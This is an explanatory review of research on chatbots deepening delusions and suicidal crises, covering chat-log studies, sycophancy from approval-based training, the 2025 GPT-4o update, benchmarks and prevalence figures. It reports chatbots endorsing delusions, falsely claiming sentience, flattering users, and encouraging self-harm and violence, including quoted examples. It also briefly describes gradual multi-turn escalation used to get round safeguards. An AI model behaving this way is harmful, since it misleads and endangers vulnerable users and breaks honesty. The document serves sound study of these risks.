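In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a chatbot encourages a delusion over thousands of messages, which a handful of cases cannot show. They studied 391,562 messages from 19 people. They used a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI, to recruit people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had already told their stories to journalists. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

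The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so their study cannot show how common delusions are among users. Almost a third of all the messages came from one participant's log. To stop that log from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the main figures by averaging the participants' individual rates.

The team first read samples of the logs and developed 28 labels for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant labels, and the researchers counted only high scores. To check the model's accuracy, they labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing its scores.

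They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.57 between the model and the majority of human raters. The humans scored 0.61 among themselves on a related measure, so people also found many of these messages hard to classify. Most of the model's mistakes were labels that the humans would not have applied. The table gives the main results and shows how many of the labelled messages in the check the human majority confirmed.

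| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Labels confirmed by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, while the one for sentience is more reliable. The paper also puts the overall rate of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Its definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does.

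Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of users without delusions, so the rate of praise and encouragement they found may be normal for a friendly chatbot. The endorsed delusions are more worrying because that label excludes fiction, and a chatbot has little reason to endorse a delusion outside fiction. The label for claims of sentience does not exclude fiction, so some of those claims may come from role-play. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages, and users expressed them in 15.5% of theirs. The higher rate for chatbots does not show that they led users into delusions, because a long reply has more room for a false claim than a short question.

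Romantic messages were also common in the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages at the same stage. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

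The researchers manually checked every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, with a third of cases in most places and 17% in another.

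Even the lower figure should be treated with caution. When people checked the model's labels, they confirmed only three of ten messages that it had marked as facilitating violence, and the same number for self-harm. Only two participants wrote five or more violent messages, so the percentages depend heavily on a few conversations. The individual examples are still serious. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

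Of the messages that the researchers could match to a model, 81% involved GPT-4o. The study therefore mostly describes one older model, although the smaller number of GPT-5 messages also contained sycophancy and delusional content.

### What 185 people reported

Researchers at King's College London studied a larger group in less detail. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled their disagreements.

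The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts. Of these, 50 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs, and in 47 the person believed that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 accounts and persecutory ones in 35. Across all 185 accounts, 39 mentioned a hospital admission, 31 mentioned a lost job, and five mentioned harm to other people. Four of the second-hand accounts reported a death by suicide. These are counts of what people wrote, and the researchers could not verify any diagnosis.

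For 70.8% of the accounts, the paired raters agreed on whether delusions were present before the third rater intervened. The kappa was only 0.52, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly 39% by chance. Different raters might therefore have reached a total noticeably different from 102. The raters disagreed partly because a short account written months later often leaves out how firmly the person held a belief or whether they ever doubted it.

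The questions also influenced the answers. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and 84% of their accounts described isolation, compared with 31% of the users' own. The form had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed with the person, so the number of delusional cases with validation could be well above 50. It also had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among the users who wrote for themselves, 52 of 95 reported a psychiatric diagnosis, though only eight reported a psychotic disorder, so the paper's overall figure of 32% for previous mental illness looks too low.

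Morrin and colleagues present their results as an early warning, not as evidence of cause. In most of the accounts that included a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This timing may partly reflect a GPT-4o update that OpenAI admitted in April had made the model too sycophantic. But chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened that August, when people could more easily remember recent events.

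The two studies are not fully independent, because the Human Line Project supplied material for both and some of the same people may appear in both. The project's chief executive is also a co-author of the King's paper. Morrin and another co-author declare funding from OpenAI for unrelated research.

### From ordinary use to fixed belief

Many of these accounts follow a similar course. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that people often begin by using a chatbot for work, education or entertainment, come to trust it, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, two participants' conversations came to centre on a great discovery or a conscious being inside the chatbot. One participant began with career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. The other began with discussions of physics, came to believe that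 they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

By this stage, contrary evidence may have little effect. One participant showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others were trying to suppress.

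This sequence comes mainly from people who reported harm. Many users presumably have long, personal conversations with a chatbot without becoming deluded, so the early steps alone do not reliably predict who will become ill.

The cases developed at very different speeds. The woman in California was in hospital after at most a few days of heavy use, while Gavalas died seven weeks after he started using Gemini. In the King's accounts that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. The man with drug-induced mania had used AI at home and at work for several years without trouble and became ill only after taking the drugs.

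In some cases, the person was already ill before the chatbot played a part. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a report on a 19-year-old man who was already receiving treatment for a first episode of psychosis. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which supported his fear of medication by telling him that "all chemicals are poisons". His illness at first seemed not to respond to drugs, but he was not taking them properly. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him to rebuild contact with other people.

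Other cases raise the possibility of a physical cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over several months that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with cold symptoms, a slight fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her doctors ran extensive physical tests. Hallucinations are unusual in this literature, appearing in only six of the 185 King's accounts, and fever with confusion can point to an illness affecting the brain. Abesadze and colleagues also include a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia and hallucinations after misinformation from a chatbot led him to replace table salt with sodium bromide. Bromide poisoning explains his symptoms without the chatbot having encouraged a delusion.

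## How can a chatbot deepen a delusion or a suicidal crisis?

The chat logs in these cases show chatbots agreeing with users a great deal, and many of the conversations were very long. Researchers have proposed several ways these two features could worsen a delusion or a suicidal crisis. They can safely measure what a model writes, because that does not require a person who is ill. Measuring how the writing affects the reader is much harder, so most of the evidence is about what chatbots write.

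### Why training on approval produces agreement

Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of their replies. A second program, called the reward model, learns to predict which replies people will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. If people even slightly prefer agreeable replies, this training can make the chatbot more sycophantic without anyone at the company intending it.

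*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophantic chatbots are and how people react to sycophancy. *Science* published the paper in March 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. The researchers gave 11 models requests for personal advice. On general questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum had blamed the writer in every post, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

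Two experiments with 1,604 people tested how sycophantic replies affect users. In one, 804 people read about an invented dispute and saw either a sycophantic or a more critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

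People were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the sycophancy probably caused these differences. But the quarrels were deliberately minor, and the researchers asked about intentions after a single conversation, so the experiments do not show that sycophancy causes delusions or lasting dependence. People rated the chatbot that gave them worse advice higher, so a company that trains on its users' approval will tend to make its chatbot more sycophantic unless it corrects for this effect.

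### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI explained the failure in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

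OpenAI's standard tests had not revealed the problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on user approval, which had helped to cause it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version because the other results were good.

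OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It said the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that this could put their mental health at risk. Outsiders cannot check this account of the training, although much of it was against the company's interest to admit.

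GPT-4o remained unsafe after the update was withdrawn. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the original version from May 2024 and found that it also accepted delusional claims at face value. They note that people rarely reported chatbot-linked delusions until about a year after that release, when later updates had made the model more sycophantic. The timing suggests that these updates may have contributed to the delusions, but growing press attention may also have led to more reports.

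### What agreement does to a belief

A simple calculation illustrates how agreement could strengthen a belief. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that strangers online are sending him coded messages. He describes his evidence to a chatbot, and it agrees with him. He assumes that such a reply is twice as likely if the belief is true as it would be if the belief were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

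new odds = old odds × 2

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Each agreeing reply doubles the odds, so the first brings them to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The next three raise the chance to about 31%, 47% and 64%, and the fifth brings the odds to 32 to 9, or about 78%.

The user has done the arithmetic correctly but misjudged the chatbot. If it is equally likely to agree whether the belief is true or false, each agreeing reply should multiply the odds by 1, and his confidence in the belief should have stayed at 10%. Even with a more honest chatbot, he should not count five replies as five independent pieces of evidence, because the same model may repeat the same mistake.

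*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller mathematical model along these lines. In its simulations, even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can become very confident of something false, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. The effect remained when the researchers prevented the chatbot from making false claims. A chatbot can still mislead someone by mentioning only the true facts that support their view.

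The effect also remained when the simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Warnings can still help, though. Suppose the user in the example thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot agrees with everything. If it doesn't, he expects it to agree 80% of the time when his belief is true and 40% when it is false. Five agreeing replies then raise his confidence in the belief only to about 13%. But he has to keep the warning in mind throughout, and a person who has not slept for days may not weigh evidence this way.

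### How a conversation carries a belief forward

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the first version of ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a long conversation. Some models can now take in more than a million tokens, and several chatbots also store details about the user between conversations.

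Once a chatbot has agreed with an idea, its agreement stays in the conversation the model reads when it writes later replies. Models adapt to patterns in their input, so earlier agreement makes further agreement more likely. Stored memory can carry the idea into later conversations. For example, if a saved note says that a user is "investigating the signals", the chatbot might mention the signals when he asks about his holiday.

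Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this process in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had delusions while using chatbots. These appear to be the same people whose chat logs the previous section described. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

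log-odds that a message endorses a delusion = the speaker's usual level + influence of the user's earlier delusional messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding about 0.7 doubles the odds. In the model, each delusional message adds some influence, which then fades. Influence builds up if new delusional messages arrive before the earlier influence has faded. The researchers call this mutual process "bidirectional belief amplification". They estimated how strong each of four kinds of influence is and how long it lasts.

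| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional replies had a weaker effect at first but lasted longer, and on average their accumulated influence roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to start delusional exchanges and the chatbot tends to keep them going. If so, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot also needs to be able to abandon its own earlier mistakes. Tests of that ability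 have to examine the replies that follow its first bad one.

The researchers also fitted a version in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it matched the data clearly worse. The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. This does not prove that the chatbot's messages caused the user's, because a developing mania might first show up in odd questions that the labels missed, then in the chatbot's replies to them, and only later in openly delusional messages from the user. The labels were also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with about a third of the cases in which the language model had marked a user's message as delusional.

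### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

Companies often train and test safeguards on single messages, but in a long conversation, the thousands of preceding words may push the model away from that training. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to depart from the intended tone, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026). Security researchers have used the same weakness to get round safeguards by starting with harmless requests and going a little further each time, building on the model's previous answers. A conversation with someone who has a growing delusion may develop in much the same way, even though that person isn't trying to get round the safeguards.

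Nicholls and colleagues directly tested the effect of conversation length. One of the researchers had played Lee, a withdrawn, depressed man, in a conversation with GPT-5, during which Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. In December 2025, the team gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. They then sent each model messages from Lee, such as proposals to stop his medication or cut off his family. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour, without knowing which model had written it.

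GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's score also rose, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky at the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low scores throughout and became more protective as the conversation grew longer. Some of their replies acknowledged that earlier messages had been wrong and used the established relationship to encourage Lee to get help.

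The study used one invented conversation and mostly one reply from each model to each message, so small differences mean little. But the large gap between the two groups shows that safeguards do not have to weaken as a conversation gets longer. Lee's later messages were much more disturbed than his early ones, which may have made the danger easier for the safer models to detect.

Results from real conversations are less encouraging. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the failure rate rose to 41.1%.

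A delusion can also make a chatbot less likely to intervene in a suicidal crisis. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares how models respond to simulated users with and without a delusion as their distress grows over a conversation. When distress was mild, the models were more likely to intervene if the user was delusional. Once distress became moderate and involved possible harm, the odds of an intervention were about 37% lower for delusional users. The models detected distress about equally well in both groups, so they apparently failed to act on it. The drop in interventions was steep in two small open models.

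Part of the reason may be that a delusion presents death as something else. In the Gavalas lawsuit, the family alleges that Gemini called death a "transference". In one of the messages reported by Nicholls and colleagues, Lee described his death as a transformation, and GPT-4o answered that it was the threshold of a new beginning. A safeguard that looks for plain statements of suicidal intent could easily miss such an exchange.

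### Human-like manner and constant availability

Chatbots write in the first person, refer to earlier conversations and express concern for the user. People tend to respond socially to such cues even when they know they are using a machine, and may come to trust the chatbot as they would a friend. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that people may also tell it unusual ideas they would hide from others, because they are less afraid of being judged. The chatbot's agreement then influences them more, and nobody else hears the idea.

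Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 people and found that every user had a chatbot that claimed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Some users devised rituals and coded messages to preserve the memory of "their" chatbot between sessions. All the users had reported harm, so the logs do not show how often an affectionate chatbot leads to harm. Trust in such a chatbot could also make it easier for a suicidal person to confide in it than in a parent or therapist, as may have happened with Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg.

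A chatbot will answer all night, and long conversations with it can replace sleep and time with people who might have questioned a strange belief or noticed that someone was in danger. Morrin and colleagues argue that people can deteriorate in this way even if no single reply is unsafe.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly clinical observation, and the cause could run the other way, since mania keeps people awake at hours when only a chatbot is available. Researchers would need to follow people over time to settle this, because testing a chatbot's replies cannot.

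### How models score

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. It tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a delusion grew and the user finally asked for help to act on it. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or harmful plan instead of stating it openly. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because companies have since replaced many of the models.

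Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, used single messages instead. They wrote 79 messages that reflected symptoms of psychosis and 79 similar messages that did not, and sent each one to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. Clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had written them. In the main analysis, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 25.84 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones in the free version, and about 8.5 times as high in the paid version, GPT-5 Auto. Separate analyses of each version gave odds ratios of 43.37 for the free version, 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for GPT-5 Auto.

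The figures of 26 and 43 are odds ratios, so they overstate how many times as likely the free version was to respond badly. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were inappropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would imply about 58% for psychotic messages, which would still be very poor but is less than 12 times as many. In *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, says they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. He thinks the test may understate the problem because it used only single messages.

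DelusionEval is the most realistic of these tests, because it uses real conversations. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. After each user message, they had the model being tested reply in place of the original chatbot. Another model, GPT-5.1, then checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The table gives some results for the newest model tested from each of four companies, along with GPT-4o and the chatbots' original replies.

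| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, so OpenAI has made progress on these behaviours. But newer models were not always better, as GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since this test, so the table does not cover their latest models.

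The original replies are a misleading baseline, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Almost any model would look better by comparison, and even GPT-4o did, although it had written most of the original replies. The gap may also exist because the test left out the stored memories and company instructions that affect ChatGPT in ordinary use. The self-harm figures depend on excerpts from only six people. The judge was also an OpenAI model, which might favour replies from the same company. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the human raters in the study by Nicholls and colleagues also gave recent OpenAI and Anthropic models much better scores than those from Google and xAI.

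Models can also detect a crisis without responding well to it. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a man's gradual slide into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the messages as signs of illness by day 3 and, on 28 of the 30 days, told the user to stop relying on it, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently described the user's condition as a clinical problem from day 21, but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Four models never consistently described the condition as a clinical problem.

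One of those four was Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored best in the 2025 benchmark. The newer script was longer, starting with mildly odd experiences and ending in psychotic ideas, and the researchers scored the replies differently. A model's rank can therefore depend a good deal on the test's design, and a good score on one test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Simulated users and whole conversations

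Simulated users let researchers send identical messages to every model and repeat the test after each update, without putting anyone who is ill at risk. These tests can show what a chatbot would write in a given situation, but not whether a real person would have believed it, asked the same next question or closed the app.

The methods have different weaknesses. With a fixed script, the imaginary user gets worse however good the chatbot's advice is. DelusionEval uses real users' conversations, but it also keeps to the original messages, so a model that might have calmed someone at the second message still has to answer the ninth as if it had not. When a language model plays the user, the conversation can change in response to the chatbot's replies, but the simulated user may behave quite unlike a real one.

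The scoring can be just as artificial. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 2,160 scenarios built from 18 reported cases. A language model rated 37% of the classified replies as making the user's situation worse. It rated them without the earlier conversation, which can determine whether a sympathetic reply is kind or dangerous. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses a program trained on Reddit posts to score how delusional each message sounds, so it measures wording rather than belief.

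Most tests also send messages through a developer interface rather than the apps the public uses. The two can differ in their instructions and memory, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares them directly.

Morrin and colleagues, who include several psychiatrists, want researchers to assess whole conversations instead of only the final reply. They compare the usual approach to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice. A better test would record when a chatbot first confirmed a delusion, whether it later corrected itself, and how long its safeguards lasted. Some companies have started to assess whole conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published a 40-turn test of replies about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 got worse as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

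The same clinicians warn that abruptly ending a dangerous conversation, as the Raines have asked ChatGPT to do, may not be safe. Psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends too early tend to have worse outcomes, and people who call crisis lines often improve during the call. Neither finding comes from studies of chatbots, so the effect of cutting off a suicidal user is unknown.

Even a complete transcript is weak evidence of a person's state of mind, so Morrin and colleagues propose asking people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue. They would then find out how the person slept. They also suggest supervised experiments that compare different levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a conversation.

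## How common are these harms, and do chatbots cause them?

Tests of a chatbot's replies cannot show how many of its users are in distress or what happens to them. The most widely quoted estimates of distress come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of each of three problems while using ChatGPT in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the shares for psychosis and suicide into 560,000 and 1.2 million people, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

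| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | People, if there are 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

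The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would be a worse mistake, since many of the same people probably come back every week.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs it was looking for, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and ran a detection system on real conversations. The company warns that the results could change materially as its methods improve. The main difficulty is that the signs are rare. Suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds them all but also wrongly flags 500 in every million of the others. It would then report about 700 per million, or 0.07%, and about five in seven of the people it flagged would be false alarms, even though it was right about 99.95% of the unaffected users. OpenAI says it accepts some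 false positives to find more of the real cases. The system can also miss people who only hint at their condition or never mention it.

These figures are more than a year old, but researchers still rely on them. Diel and colleagues cited them in August 2026 and noted that no one had independently verified them. Other companies' figures mostly describe how people use their chatbots. Anthropic, for example, estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship, according to Moore and colleagues.

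OpenAI counted distress that appears in chats, which is different from harm that the chats do. Many of these people would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT, and some may have felt better after using it. Getting from distress to harm would take two more numbers:

people harmed = people in distress × share who receive a harmful reply × share of those whom the reply makes worse

OpenAI has estimated only the number of people in distress. It also tests ChatGPT's replies, but it uses deliberately difficult conversations and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. No one knows how often a harmful reply makes someone worse. The formula also leaves out people who were well until a chatbot started their problems.

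Distress on this scale is not surprising in itself. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 80,000 US students in which 11% had considered suicide in the past year. A yearly figure for students is not directly comparable with a weekly figure for ChatGPT users, but it suggests that any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them.

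Many people also use chatbots specifically for support. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship, while an estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Among teenagers, figures range from 13% in a US survey about emotional support to 25% in a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people that Aquilina cites. The survey questions differed, so these figures do not show a trend.

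### How many suicides would happen anyway?

The World Health Organization (WHO) put the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Suppose that a chatbot has 900 million regular users, that they die by suicide at the global rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on them. The expected number of deaths is:

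900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 80,000 a year

That is more than 1,500 a week. The result is only a rough guide, because a chatbot's users are not representative of the world's population and suicide rates vary by age and country. The rate is also uncertain. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough to use directly. WHO has to use models to estimate rates for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. WHO also thinks countries probably under-report suicide more than most other causes of death.

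If one in twenty of those 80,000 people had told the chatbot about their despair, there would be a distressing chat log in about 4,000 deaths a year, even if the chatbot had caused none of them. The few dozen court cases are therefore no evidence that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

They are not evidence that chatbots are safe, either. A chatbot that raised or lowered the risk among its users by 1% would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. Neither effect would stand out in national or global statistics, since the global rate moved by about 1% between 2019 and 2021.

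The calculation weakens any argument from the number of cases, because coincidence can explain why some ChatGPT users die by suicide. But it does not affect the evidence from individual transcripts, such as ChatGPT telling Adam Raine to keep his pain from his mother, which coincidence cannot explain.

The same problem affects psychosis. Buck and Maheux (2026) point out in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* that schizophrenia and related disorders usually emerge after a period of milder symptoms in the late teens to mid-twenties, and that people of that age are among the heaviest adopters of chatbots. Many people who have a first episode today will therefore have used a chatbot shortly beforehand, whatever caused their illness.

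### What hospital records show

Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have searched hospital records for signs of chatbot-linked harm. These records have an advantage over lawsuits and press reports because clinicians wrote them while treating patients, not to win a case or attract readers.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes the Danish study by Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group. Østergaard is the psychiatrist who first suggested that chatbots might bring on delusions. The group searched more than 10 million notes in the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

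They judged that chatbot use was potentially harmful for 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems as they might with a therapist, or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks.

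The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, but this is not the rate of harm among psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only another product, such as Gemini or Replika. The researchers say their results do not show how often such harm occurs. They also did not know what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

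The definition of potential harm was also broad. It covered patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, though they might otherwise have been just as deluded about something else. It also covered patients who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whether or not the answer affected them.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because many more probably went unrecorded. That is plausible, but staff are also unlikely to have recorded every case in which a chatbot helped or made no difference. He accepts that such notes probably increased over time partly because staff became more aware.

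The Vanderbilt researchers searched for a wider range of AI terms but kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. They found 73 such patients with relevant notes between December 2022 and April 2026, according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Three raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis and 17 had used AI neutrally, while the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. Unlike the Danish study, this one separated delusions about AI from delusions that a chatbot may have contributed to.

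In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters thought the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition. The researchers conclude that AI psychosis is "infrequent but real". Their evidence that it is real is the raters' reading of notes that other clinicians wrote, presumably often based on what the patient or family told them. A note that a chatbot agreed with a patient is good evidence of what the patient reported, but weaker evidence that the agreement made the illness worse.

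Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher proportion than in the other two groups. Chatbots may be particularly dangerous at this early stage, when a belief is still forming. But patients in a first episode also tend to be younger and may use chatbots more, and doctors may ask people who have just become ill more about their recent lives.

Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with that model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence that sycophancy contributed. More than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so most cases would probably have fallen in those months anyway.

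### Surveys of users

Surveys include people who have never seen a psychiatrist or a lawyer. Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 online in July 2025 and analysed 952 responses. Participants completed a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they were. About 28% scored above the cut-off for elevated risk, which is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis.

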